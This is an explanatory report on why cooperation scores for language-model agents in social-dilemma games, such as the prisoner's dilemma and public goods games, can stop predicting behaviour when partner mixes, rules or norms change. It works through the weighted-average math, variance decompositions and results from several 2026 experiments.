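# How cooperation scores for AI agents lose validity as the agents they meet change

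## What a cooperation score is and what it is meant to predict

A cooperation score summarises how often, or how well, an AI agent cooperates in a set of test games. The agent is typically a language model that acts on someone's behalf, for example by bargaining over a price or dividing a shared budget, and increasingly the other party is an agent too. People who deploy such agents want the score to predict how the agent will treat others after the test. But testers measure the score with particular partners and rules, and these can change even when the agent does not.

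Suppose a manufacturer wants an agent to buy its packaging. It tests the agent against the negotiating agents that suppliers use at the time, and the agent gets a cooperation score of 0.85 out of 1. The manufacturer then gives it a budget and leaves it to work. A year later, the agent's prompt is unchanged, but most suppliers have replaced their negotiators, so it deals mainly with agents that did not exist when it was tested. The score of 0.85 may no longer be a fair forecast of how well it cooperates.

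The case is invented, but companies already use agents to buy and negotiate. In November 2026, Amazon began letting companies give agents a budget for purchases in its business software shop and decide which purchases still need a person's approval (Shao, 2026, *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*). Walmart uses negotiating agents from Pactum for small contracts with thousands of suppliers (Liang and Xu, 2026, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*). Liang and Xu also ran 9,840 negotiations between language models. When both sides were copies of one model, the buyer took 40% of the gains on average with OpenAI's models and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. When the leading models of different providers met, swapping which provider's model was the seller changed the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. These figures measure how the gains were divided rather than cooperation, but they come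 from a controlled experiment and suggest that a bargaining result doesn't depend on one agent alone.

### Social dilemmas

Most of the test games are social dilemmas, in which each player gains by looking after itself, but all end up worse off if everyone does so. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below come from *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cooperation among language models. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player choosing the row.

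| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 3 points instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So a player who cares only about its own points defects in either case, and two such players get 1 point each when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Whatever the other player does, cooperating lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the other's by 2.

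In a repeated game, the same players play many rounds and remember earlier ones, so a player who defects now can lose the other players' cooperation later. Tewolde and colleagues continued their repeated games with probability 0.8 after every round, so a game lasted five rounds on average. A short calculation shows that the better strategy then depends on the partner. Against a partner who cooperates until the first betrayal and defects ever after, always cooperating earns 10 points on average and always defecting earns 7. Against a partner who always defects, always cooperating earns nothing and always defecting earns 5 on average.

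A public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each player can contribute to a common pot, which grows by some factor before all the players share it equally. In the three-player version in *CoopEval*, each player gets 1.5 if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. If only one player doesn't contribute, that player gets 2 and the other two get 1 each.

### From play to a score

The simplest score is the cooperation rate, the share of decisions that are cooperative. *Coopshift* (2026) computes this rate for each of six games, using the game's designated cooperative action, and averages the six rates with equal weight. Other scores are based on points. Tewolde and colleagues rescale payoffs so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, which turns an average of 1.6 points in the prisoner's dilemma into 0.6. The two kinds of score can differ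 widely. In that game, a player who always defects against a constant cooperator has a cooperation rate of 0 and a rescaled payoff of 2.

A third method keeps only the agents' order. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) describes a contest in which agents from 25 teams haggled over fruit, organised strikes and negotiated alliances between villages. The organisers rescaled the raw points in each scenario from 0, the theoretical minimum, to 1, the maximum, and the average agent scored 0.426. But they used Elo ratings, as in chess, for their main comparison because raw points from differently configured scenarios were not comparable.

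A cooperation score depends on the games its builder chooses. In the single-round games of *CoopEval*, recent models almost always defected, and only the older GPT-4o cooperated more often, about half the time. A cooperation rate from those games alone would barely distinguish recent models from one another.

### Who sits on the other side

Testers must also choose partners for the scored agent, which is the agent whose behaviour the score should predict. The easiest partners to obtain are copies of that agent. Testing an agent with copies of itself is called self-play, and testing it with different agents is called cross-play. A counterpart is any agent or person the scored agent deals with, during the test or afterwards.

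In self-play, an agent that responds to others and an agent that follows a fixed habit can produce the same record. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, had six copies of a model play a ten-round public goods game in which the players risked losing all the money they had kept if the common pot missed its target. Four of the five models tested contributed roughly an equal share at every positive level of risk, but four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing could only lose them money. The researchers then replaced the copies with scripted partners who contributed nothing, which put the target out of reach. Every model still contributed something, though it would have kept more money by contributing nothing.

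How well self-play results carry over to play with other models seems to depend on the game. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), larger models that cooperated with their own copies in every round of the prisoner's dilemma fell into mutual defection with a model of 8 billion parameters. The small model defected, and the larger one defected in response. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports a milder effect in Hanabi, a card game in which all players share one score. Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points and o4-mini 11.3 in teams of their own kind, and mixed teams scored in between. Since no player in Hanabi can gain at a teammate's expense, this result is only weak evidence that self-play scores carry over to bargaining.

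Cross-play also requires choosing a partner mix, which is the share of the scored agent's interactions that falls to each type of counterpart. Tewolde and colleagues state that in games of this kind one can measure an agent's performance only relative to a population of agents. Their basic score averages an agent's payoffs over every possible match-up, which amounts to assuming that all six tested models are equally common. Smith and colleagues vary the mix. The scored agent's strategy fills most of the seats in their "resident" scenarios and a minority in their "visitor" scenarios, where the other players follow another strategy.

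A partner profile lists the scored agent's cooperation rate separately for each type of counterpart, instead of giving one overall number. The overall rate is the average of these rates, weighted by how common each type is. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) provides an example in *Not a Monolith*. He asked models from four Chinese laboratories to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, had one separate model turn them all into code, and let each laboratory's strategies play one another in a simulated tournament. The first three columns of figures show how readily the cooperative strategies cooperated, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last shows how readily the aggressive strategies cooperated with them.

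| Model | With aggressive | With cooperative | With neutral | Aggressive strategies, in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.371 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.281 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.001 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.294 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.293 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.334 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.320 |

With equal weights, the four rows average between 0.67 and 0.79, but these averages don't show that Qwen3-Max's cooperative strategies almost never cooperate with aggressive ones. Each laboratory's strategies met only opponents from the same laboratory, and Qwen3-Max's aggressive strategies never cooperated, while the other three laboratories' did so around 30% of the time. So we can't conclude that Qwen3-Max's cooperative strategies are harsher than the rest. The first column follows the last closely, as one would expect if all four sets of cooperative strategies simply returned the treatment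 they got. Profiles are comparable between agents only if "aggressive" refers to the same opponents for each.

### What it means for a score to predict

In psychology, a tester can validate a test by correlating its results with an independent measure of the thing of interest, called the criterion. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, use the term predictive validity when the criterion is measured some time after the test, and concurrent validity when the two are measured at essentially the same time. In their example, an employer gives job applicants a test with blocks, but is interested only in what the result predicts. Likewise, the manufacturer with the purchasing agent cares about the prisoner's dilemma only for what the score predicts. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, applies the term predictive validity to AI agents, for whether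 an evaluation score predicts performance in deployment.

A manufacturer that checks the score against the agent's dealings in the week of the test has evidence of concurrent validity. This does not show whether the score will still hold a year later, and long-term studies of deployed agents are lacking. The Concordia contest offers a hint that scores may not hold, since several participants reported that their agents scored markedly higher on the public practice scenarios than on the unseen ones in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues suspect that the agents were overfitted to the practice scenarios.

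A forecast can fail on ranking accuracy or on calibration. Ranking accuracy, which statisticians call discrimination, is how well a score puts agents in the right order. Calibration is how closely predicted rates match observed rates. *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* gives the example of patients with a predicted risk of 30%, of whom 30% should go on to have the event. The following invented table lists five agents, their scores read as predicted cooperation rates, and two possible sets of rates a year later.

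| Agent | Score | Later rate, harsher partners | Later rate, reshuffled order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| E | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.71 |

With harsher partners, every agent cooperates 30 percentage points less than its score predicts. The scores still rank the agents perfectly, so a company that used them only to pick the most cooperative agent would still pick A. In the last column, the average rate is 0.70, as predicted, and no agent's rate differs from its prediction by more than 5 percentage points. But the order is nearly reversed (the rank correlation is −0.8), and A is now fourth. This second kind of failure can happen only if the scores are close together or calibration is tested only on averages, because scores that were far apart and individually accurate would also rank the agents correctly.

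Medicine has a documented case of a model that ranks people well but is poorly calibrated. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models that estimate a person's ten-year risk of heart disease, validated on 2 million British patients. The two were almost equally good at telling higher-risk from lower-risk patients, scoring 0.771 and 0.776 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model with the slightly higher score overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the other model, which was well calibrated. This is an analogy for AI agents, but the threshold is used in the same way. A company that lets any agent with a score above 0.8 buy without human approval relies on the scores being well calibrated, and ranking agents correctly is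 not enough. Elo ratings cannot be used for such a rule because they contain no cooperation rate to compare with later behaviour.

### Four things that can change

Smith and colleagues distinguish the rules and dynamics of a setting from the population of players in it. Both can change between the time a score is validated and the time someone relies on it, and so can the scored agent itself and the norms its counterparts follow.

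The scored agent includes the prompt as well as the underlying model. Among the factors varied in Liang and Xu's negotiation experiment, the degree of patience written into the prompts accounted for 90% of the variation in how the two sides divided the gains. Anyone who edits that part of the prompt therefore has a different agent for scoring purposes.

The partner mix changes when new counterparts arrive or when the old ones become more or less common.

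The platform and its rules determine who meets whom, what the parties can say and what they can commit to. When Liang and Xu restricted agents to numeric offers, the buyer's share between two copies of GPT-5-mini rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. The shift was larger in *CoopEval*, where the same six models playing the same four dilemmas had an average rescaled payoff of 0.07 without any aid to cooperation and 0.80 once they could sign contracts about payments. Matching rules also matter, at least for people. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), human cooperation was 56.1% with a fixed partner and 28.5% with shuffled partners. Most of the language models tested there stayed highly cooperative under both arrangements, so a rule change may not affect agents the way it affects people.

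Norms are the shared expectations about what counts as fair dealing and what deserves a penalty. If the same supplier agents on the same platform came to treat a first quote as binding, a purchasing agent that kept haggling would look to them like a cheat. Norms are the hardest of the four to isolate because an observer can only infer them from the counterparts' behaviour. In the Concordia contest, agents did 10 to 20 percentage points worse in scenarios that the designers had marked in advance as requiring players to follow a convention, which is indirect evidence that norms matter.

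A new model version or a rewritten prompt is an obvious reason to test an agent again, and whoever makes the change knows about it. But counterparts, platforms and norms can change without the agent's owner doing anything. From here on, this report covers those changes and assumes that the scored agent's model, prompt and tools stay the same. The agent's behaviour can still change. Qwen3-Max's cooperative strategies ran the same code in every match of the tournament, but their cooperation ranged from 1.000 to 0.001 depending on the opponent.

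## How a score depends on the mix of partners

Written as a formula, the weighted average of a partner profile shows how far a score can move when the partner mix changes. Let q(j) be the share of partner type j in the mix, and let c(i, j) be agent i's cooperation rate with that type. Agent i's score is

S(i) = Σⱼ q(j) × c(i, j),

where Σⱼ means adding up the products over all partner types. An agent that has 80% of its interactions with partners it treats at 0.9, and 20% with partners it treats at 0.4, scores 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80.

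For two-party interactions, this is true by definition for any agent, as long as every partner belongs to exactly one type. We can use it to forecast the agent's score under a different mix if we assume that its profile stays fixed.

### How far the score can move

Suppose the mix changes from q to q′ and the profile stays the same. Subtracting the old score from the new one gives

S′(i) − S(i) = Σⱼ [q′(j) − q(j)] × c(i, j).

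Some types gain share and others lose it. Since the shares add up to 1 before and after, the total gain equals the total loss. Call this amount D. It is the total variation distance between the two mixes, and one can also compute it as half the sum of the absolute differences |q′(j) − q(j)|. In effect, a fraction D of the agent's interactions has moved from some partner types to others. Moving an interaction changes its expected cooperation rate by at most the gap between the highest and the lowest rate in the profile, so

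|S′(i) − S(i)| ≤ D × (highest rate − lowest rate).

The change reaches this bound when all the types that lose share are at one end of the profile and all the types that gain share are at the other.

Zúñiga Bolívar's simulated tournaments come close to this worst case. He started some populations with equal numbers of aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents, and others with 8 aggressive agents, 2 cooperative and 2 neutral. If we read these populations as partner mixes, the aggressive share rises from 1/3 to 2/3 and D is 1/3. For Qwen3-Max's cooperative strategies, whose low rate of 0.001 was with aggressive opponents, this gives

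- equal mix: (0.001 + 1.000 + 1.000) / 3 = 0.667
- 8:2:2 mix: (8 × 0.001 + 2 × 1.000 + 2 × 1.000) / 12 = 0.334

The score falls by 0.333, and the bound is 1/3 × 0.999 = 0.333. The population is so small that the score also depends on the fact that an agent never meets itself. A cooperative agent in the 8:2:2 population has 11 possible partners, only one of them cooperative, and its score would be 0.273.

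An earlier study, *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), gives comparable profiles for American models. It ran the same kind of tournament, except that each provider's own model turned the strategies into code. The scores below are calculated from the cooperative strategies' profiles in both studies.

| Model | Rate with aggressive opponents | Score in equal mix | Score in 8:2:2 mix |
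|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 0.001 | 0.667 | 0.334 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.026 | 0.655 | 0.341 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.088 | 0.696 | 0.392 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.294 | 0.765 | 0.529 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.298 | 0.760 | 0.529 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.334 | 0.778 | 0.556 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.371 | 0.790 | 0.581 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.630 | 0.876 | 0.753 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro's score falls by about 0.21 and Qwen3-Max's by 0.33, because DeepSeek's lowest cooperation rate is higher. Seven of the eight falls are within 0.001 of the upper bound. The exception is GPT-5.4 Mini, whose score falls by 0.315 when the bound is 0.325. Its cooperative strategies cooperated with neutral opponents at a rate of 0.940, so that rate had slightly less room to fall.

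The table compares each model with itself under two mixes. It does not rank the models, because each model's strategies again met only opponents written by the same model, so the models faced different opponents. Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies, for instance, were unusually mild, cooperating with cooperative opponents at a rate of 0.629.

An agent's score changes little with the mix of partners if it cooperates at about the same rate with all of them. Qwen3-Max's aggressive strategies score 0 in any mix, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's, whose cooperation rates range from 0.119 to 0.281 depending on the partner, only go from 0.224 to 0.171 when the mix changes. A stable score is therefore not a sign of a good agent, since an agent that cheats everyone will have a more stable score than one that treats its partners as they treat it.

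The bound is of limited use partly because partner types are usually coarse. Zúñiga Bolívar's "aggressive" label covers 25 strategies per model. Qwen3-Max's 25 strategies under each label all had the same cooperation rate, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's varied more, so its rate of 0.371 may average over opponents that got quite different treatment. If the harsher opponents became more common within the label, that rate would change even though the recorded mix had not.

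The other is that a new type of partner has no entry in the profile, so we know only that its rate lies between 0 and 1. Suppose 60% of the dealings of the manufacturer's purchasing agent, which scored 0.85, are now with negotiators it was never tested against, and the other 40% are with a fair cross-section of the old ones. The old partners contribute 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.34 to the score and the new ones anything from 0 to 0.6, so the present score could be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.94.

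### When the ranking reverses

If every agent's score fell by the same amount, a company could still use the scores to pick the most cooperative agent. But agents with different profiles do not fall together. Take two invented agents and two types of partner. The steady agent cooperates 70% of the time with everyone. The responsive agent cooperates 100% of the time with cooperators and 10% of the time with defectors. If d is the share of defectors among the partners, the steady agent scores 0.7 and the responsive agent scores

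(1 − d) × 1.0 + d × 0.1 = 1 − 0.9d.

The two scores are equal when 0.9d = 0.3, or when a third of the partners defect. Although neither agent changes, the responsive agent leads by 0.91 to 0.70 with 10% defectors and trails by 0.55 to 0.70 with 50%.

Two agents can change places only if each has a higher rate than the other with some type of partner. Either agent will then score higher overall in a mix where the types it does better with are common enough. In the table above, GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen3-Max change places between the two mixes because GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies were a little more cooperative than Qwen3-Max's with aggressive opponents and a little less with neutral ones. The margins are about 0.01 and the two models had no common partners, so this example illustrates the arithmetic but is not evidence about the models.

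The bound also applies to one agent's lead over another, using the difference between their profiles instead of a single profile. The responsive agent is ahead by 0.3 with cooperators and behind by 0.6 with defectors, a range of 0.9. Its lead of 0.21 at 10% defectors therefore remains under any change of mix smaller than 0.21 / 0.9, or about 23 percentage points. This gives the same crossing as before, at one third defectors.

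This also makes a ranking easy to manipulate. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, point out that adding many copies of an opponent an agent beats can inflate the agent's Elo rating. A developer could raise a cooperation score in the same way by filling the test with partners its agent cooperates well with. Another weakness of Elo is that it assumes a single order of strength that holds against every opponent. In the paper's Go data, a version of AlphaGo with a value network beat a version with a policy network 70% of the time, the policy version beat the program Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. The Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

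Balduzzi and colleagues propose choosing the weights by treating the evaluation as a game and computing an equilibrium. Under their method, called Nash averaging, adding a redundant copy of an agent doesn't change the result. This property is sensible for a contest between programs, but I think it is wrong for a forecast.

If one supplier's negotiator has a thousand copies in the market, the purchasing agent will meet it a thousand times as often as a negotiator with only one copy. A score meant to predict the purchasing agent's behaviour therefore has to count every copy.

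### Agent effects, partner effects and interactions

Whether a change of partners only lowers all scores or also reorders them depends on where the variation in cooperation comes from. The social relations model, which psychologists developed to study behaviour between pairs of people, separates the sources of this variation. *Social Relations Modeling Information* (Kenny, 1998) illustrates the model with trust. Sandy's actor effect is how much she tends to trust others, and her partner effect is how much others tend to trust her. Her relationship effect toward Mark is how much she trusts him beyond what her actor effect and his partner effect would predict.

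Applied to cooperation rates, with agents as actors and partner types as partners, the model is

c(i, j) = m + a(i) + b(j) + g(i, j),

where m is the overall average, a(i) the agent effect, b(j) the partner effect and g(i, j) the interaction between the two. Putting this into the weighted average gives

S(i) = m + a(i) + Σⱼ q(j) × b(j) + Σⱼ q(j) × g(i, j).

The third term does not contain i, so if harsher partners become more common, it falls by the same amount for every agent. This makes the scores less well calibrated but does not change the ranking. Only the last term, the interaction, can change two agents' scores by different amounts and so change their order. Balduzzi and colleagues reach the equivalent result for agents tested on tasks, where averages explain the data fully only if each result equals the agent's skill minus the task's difficulty.

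The steady and responsive agents show how the split works. The table gives every cell equal weight.

| | With cooperators | With defectors | Average | Agent effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Steady agent** | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | +0.075 |
| **Responsive agent** | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.55 | −0.075 |
| **Average** | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.625 | |
| **Partner effect** | +0.225 | −0.225 | | |

Adding the agent and partner effects to the overall mean gives a predicted rate of 0.625 − 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.775 for the responsive agent with cooperators. The actual rate is 1.00, so the interaction is +0.225. The other three cells have interactions of the same size, two of them negative. Squaring and averaging the effects gives the variance of each part. About 5% of the total comes from the agents, 47% from the partners and 47% from the interaction. A tester who reports only the two agents' averages, 0.70 and 0.55,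 leaves out the partner and interaction parts, which make up most of the variance.

The same calculation can be done on real strategies within a single laboratory, where all strategies faced the same opponents. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, treating the three attitudes both as agents and as partners, 54% of the variance lies between agents, 37% between partners and 8% in the interaction. For Qwen3-Max the shares are 40%, 40% and 20%. Each split is based on nine averages, so it leaves out differences between strategies with the same label. But for both models, the aggressive strategies are less cooperative than the cooperative ones with every type of opponent, so no mix of partners would put them ahead.

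So an interaction is necessary for a reversal but not sufficient. *Genetic Effects at Pleiotropic Loci Are Context-Dependent* calls an interaction "crossing" if it changes the rank order of genetic effects between environments, and "spreading" if it changes only the size of the differences. In that study, 17% of the loci had crossing interactions. *Genomic selection strategies to overcome genotype by environment interactions* makes a similar distinction for aquaculture breeding, between candidates changing rank and candidates only being more spread out in one environment than in another. The distinction also applies to AI agents, though these studies don't show how common crossing is among them.

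We should also expect agents' scores to spread out when the outcome is a yes or a no. *Methods and Software for the Multilevel Social Relations Model* (Koster, Leckie and colleagues, 2019) handles such data by adding up the effects on a hidden scale and counting a yes whenever the total exceeds zero. Suppose two agents stand at 1 and 2 on that scale, with random variation of standard deviation 1. They cooperate 84% and 98% of the time. A harsher partner who takes 2 points off both brings them to 16% and 50%. Their order stays the same, but the gap grows from 14 to 34 percentage points, even though the partner lowered both agents equally on the hidden scale.

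Koster and colleagues' worked example shows that an actor's own tendency can explain little of the variance in behavior. It uses a survey in which 33 employees at a technology firm each named the co-workers they turned to for advice. Differences in how many people employees named accounted for about 14% of the variance. How often others named a given colleague accounted for about 43%, and the particular pair accounted for another 43% or so. The example is an analogy, since it concerns people and advice, but a firm that scored its employees on "advice-seeking" would be in the same position as a tester who finds a weak agent effect.

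Estimating the split takes more data than computing a score. Every agent has to meet several partners, preferably the same ones the other agents meet. Each pairing also has to run more than once, because a single measurement cannot separate a real relationship effect from random error (Locke, 2016, *Social Relations Model*).

With few partners, the interaction also affects the agents' averages and makes the agents look more different than they are. Kenny's *Mathematics of the SRM* shows this with ratings among six people. The estimated variance between actors was 1.772 with all six, 1.894 with groups of five and 2.112 with groups of four. After a correction for this effect, it was 1.306 in each case.

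When agents respond differently to particular partners, a score averaged over a few partners can be a poor predictor of the score with others. In an invented example, the variance between agents is 0.01, the interaction variance is 0.04, and a tester averages each agent's cooperation rate over four partners drawn at random. The averages then have a variance of 0.01 + 0.04/4 = 0.02, half of which is due to the choice of partners. If four new partners from the same population replace the old ones, the expected correlation between old and new scores is 0.01/0.02 = 0.5, even with no measurement error. With 40 partners each time, it would be about 0.91. A ranking of agents can therefore fail after a change of partners even when the new partners are, on average, no harsher than the old.

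### Groups of three or more

The weighted average assumes that the agent faces one partner at a time. In a group, its behaviour may depend on who else is present. For example, an agent that plays in groups of three might cooperate only if both of the others are cooperators. If half of all its co-players are defectors, its score depends on how they are grouped. It scores 0.5 if cooperators and defectors are always in separate groups, because it then meets two cooperators half the time, and 0 if every group contains one of each. The partner mix is the same in both cases, so D is zero, and the bound for pairs would wrongly imply that the score cannot change.

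The average still works if an agent responds to each co-player separately and its cooperation rate is the mean of those responses. Something similar holds for payoffs. In the three-player public goods game from *CoopEval*, each contributor adds 0.5 to everyone's payoff whatever the third player does, so the effects of the co-players' contributions can be summed. They can't be summed in a game with a threshold, because the value of one contribution depends on whether the others have given enough. *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (2013), a review, concludes that group interactions in general do not reduce to a sum of pairwise ones. *Evolutionary games in the multiverse* (2010) finds that results derived for pairs fail in games with more players and more than two strategies.

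Experiments with people suggest that behaviour, too, depends on more than how co-players act on average. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Variance, norms and cooperative behavior in public goods games*, asked 120 participants how much of 20 units they would contribute in a group of four, given what each of the other three contributed. Those three contributions always totalled 30 units, so the participants' own financial incentives did not change.

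| Contributions of the other three | Average contribution in response |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 5.23 |
| 5, 8, 17 | 4.21 |
| 0, 11, 19 | 3.35 |

The decline came entirely from the 57.5% of participants who ever contributed anything, whose average fell from 9.09 to 5.83. This rules out a forecast based on the mean contribution alone, but it does not quite prove that the whole composition matters. The same pattern would appear if people responded to each co-player separately and lowered their own contributions more in response to a low contribution than they raised them in response to a high one.

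Group members behave more alike when they play together repeatedly. Nielsen and Pfattheicher (2024), in *Separating individual and group-level cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, reanalysed ten datasets with 4,556 human players. The group-level share of variance in cooperation typically started near zero and settled between 20% and 50% around the fifth round. It was higher where players could punish one another and close to zero in groups of eight or more. Nielsen and Pfattheicher warn against attributing the rest of the variance to individual character, since it also includes measurement error and reactions that make group members behave less alike.

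For groups, then, the formula has to average over whole compositions:

S(i) = Σₖ p(k) × c(i, k).

Here k lists how many co-players of each type are present, p(k) is the share of the agent's groups with that composition, and c(i, k) is its cooperation rate in such groups. Huynh and colleagues average payoffs in the same way for their six-player game, where replacing one player could make an otherwise successful group miss its target. They measured a model's average payoff in groups containing one to six copies of it, and weighted each average by the probability of that composition when players are drawn at random from a population.

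Profiling an agent in groups takes far more testing than profiling it in pairs. With three types of partner, a pairwise profile has 3 entries, but a group of five co-players can have 21 compositions. With five types, it can have 126.

Scores in group games can also be more sensitive to small changes in the population than scores in two-party play. The bound still holds if D measures the distance between the two sets of compositions, but that distance can be several times the change in the partner mix. For example, an agent in a six-player game might cooperate only when all five other players are cooperators. If every potential partner is a cooperator, it scores 1. If 5% of them become defectors and seats are filled at random from a large population, the chance that all five other players are cooperators is 0.95⁵, or 0.77. The agent's score falls by 23 percentage points, while the same change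 could lower a score in two-party play by at most 5.

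## Experiments that change an agent's partners

The formula for a score assumes the agent's partner profile is known, but only experiments can show how much a real profile varies from one partner to the next. Researchers published several such experiments in 2026, most with language models and one with people. All used test games, so they show how a change of partners can affect cooperation, but not how often deployed agents' partners change.

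### Scripted partners in a game of shared risk

Huynh and colleagues ran the most thorough of these experiments, with 3,950 games of the ten-round public goods game in which players can lose their savings. Each of six players starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 in every round. If the pot reaches 120 units, all players keep what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with a probability p that the players know. The fair share, an equal split of the target, is 20 units each, or 2 per round. Players who all contribute the fair share keep 20 units each for certain, while players who all contribute nothing keep 40 each with probability 1 − p, so reaching the target leaves them with more on average only if p is above one half.

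In one design, a model played with five identical scripted players. It saw their past moves but wasn't told they were scripted. The table shows each model's average total contribution, out of 40. The last column shows the share of between-game variation explained by partner type.

| Model | With copies of itself | Partners always give 0 | Partners always give 2 | Partners always give 4 | Explained by partner type |
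|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 7.8 | 21.1 | 15.3 | 69% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 13.9 | 20.0 | 10.9 | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 8.5 | 20.0 | 4.5 | 92% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.4 | 29.9 | 18.1 | 20.4 | 92% |
| Grok 4.20 | 35.1 | 30.7 | 29.9 | 32.9 | 3% |

The first four models responded to their partners but hardly at all to the risk level. The risk level and its interaction with partner type together explained at most 5% of the variation, whereas they would have explained half for a player who always made the most profitable choice. With partners who always give 2, for example, the most profitable total rises from 0 to 20 once p passes one half, but no model's average changed by more than 2 units between low and high risk.

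All five models met the same scripts, so we can also use the table to split the variance in their averages. Across the three scripts, differences between agents account for 69% of it, differences between partner types for 6% and the interaction of the two for 25%. Much of the agents' share comes from Grok 4.20, which gives far more than the rest. Without it, agents account for 39%, partner types for 18% and the interaction for 42%.

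The interaction is large enough to change the ranking. In self-play, Qwen3-235B contributes the least of the five models and Claude Haiku 4.5 the second most. With partners who give nothing, Qwen3-235B contributes the second most and Claude Haiku 4.5 the least, about a quarter of Qwen's contribution. The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.1. The simulated tournaments in the previous section could not establish such a reversal because each model's strategies faced a different set of opponents.

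An agent's score can fall beside generous partners as well as harsh ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna all gave less when their partners gave nothing and also when their partners always gave 4. Five partners who always give 4 fill the pot on their own. With these partners, GPT-5.6 Luna's contribution dropped from 20.0 to 4.5 units, so someone who saw only its score could easily conclude that its partners had become less cooperative.

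High contributions also don't always help anyone. When their partners gave nothing, Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 each contributed more than 11 units per game after the target had become impossible to reach, while the other three models contributed at most 0.2. A score based on contributions would rank Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 highest, even though they wasted the most.

### Groups that mix real models

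Partner type explains so much of the variation partly because the scripts are extreme. In another design, Huynh and colleagues put two models in the same group, giving the first model one to five seats and the second model the rest. The researchers ran 1,500 such games at three risk levels.

Leaving out Grok 4.20, there are twelve ways to group one model with five copies of another. In all twelve, the single model's average contribution was within 2.1 units of its self-play average, or about 5% of its starting money, so a self-play score would have been a good forecast. This is the best evidence here that a score can stay valid when all of an agent's partners change, at least when the new partners behave much like the old ones.

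Grok 4.20 behaves differently from the other models, and most of them contributed less when it was present. As the number of Grok seats rose from one to five, the average contribution per seat fell from 20.9 to 16.1 units for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 19.5 to 14.6 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and from 18.7 to 10.5 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Qwen3-235B's average rose slightly, from 19.1 to 20.8.

The three declines would look alike in a cooperation rate, but they have different causes. About 90% of the shortfall of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite came after the pot had reached its target, when no more contributions were needed. For GPT-5.6 Luna, that share was 32%. It gave less from the start and let its generous partners make up the difference, which is closer to what people usually mean by free-riding.

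### When the outcome changes and the agent does not

A group's success can collapse even though the scored agent behaves exactly as before. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite shows this most clearly:

| The other five seats | Gemini's average contribution | Games reaching the target |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself | 20.0 | 60 of 60 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.0 | 0 of 30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 14.6 | 30 of 30 |

In groups with Qwen3-235B, Gemini contributes the same amount as in self-play, and every group fails. In groups with Grok 4.20, it contributes about a quarter less, and every group succeeds. A score based on contributions would change only with Grok, while a score based on payoffs or group success would fall sharply with Qwen. When a score no longer holds, the agent therefore can't be blamed until it is clear whether the score measures contributions or outcomes.

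A single partner can be enough to make a group miss its target. Groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen3-235B agent reached the target of 120 units in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen3-235B typically gives 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, for a total of 18. If the other five agents each give exactly their fair share of 20, the pot ends at 118. When the pot stood at 108 before the last round, the group could reach the target if all six agents gave 2 units, but Qwen3-235B gave nothing in 92% of its decisions, while Gemini gave nothing in 0.1%.

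Groups of five Claude Haiku 4.5 agents and one Qwen3-235B agent succeeded in all 30 games, because Claude tends to give slightly more than its share. Huynh and colleagues also calculated that 298 of the 323 failed groups containing Qwen would have succeeded if Qwen had given 2 instead of 0 in the last round, assuming every other move stayed the same. They did not test this change in actual games.

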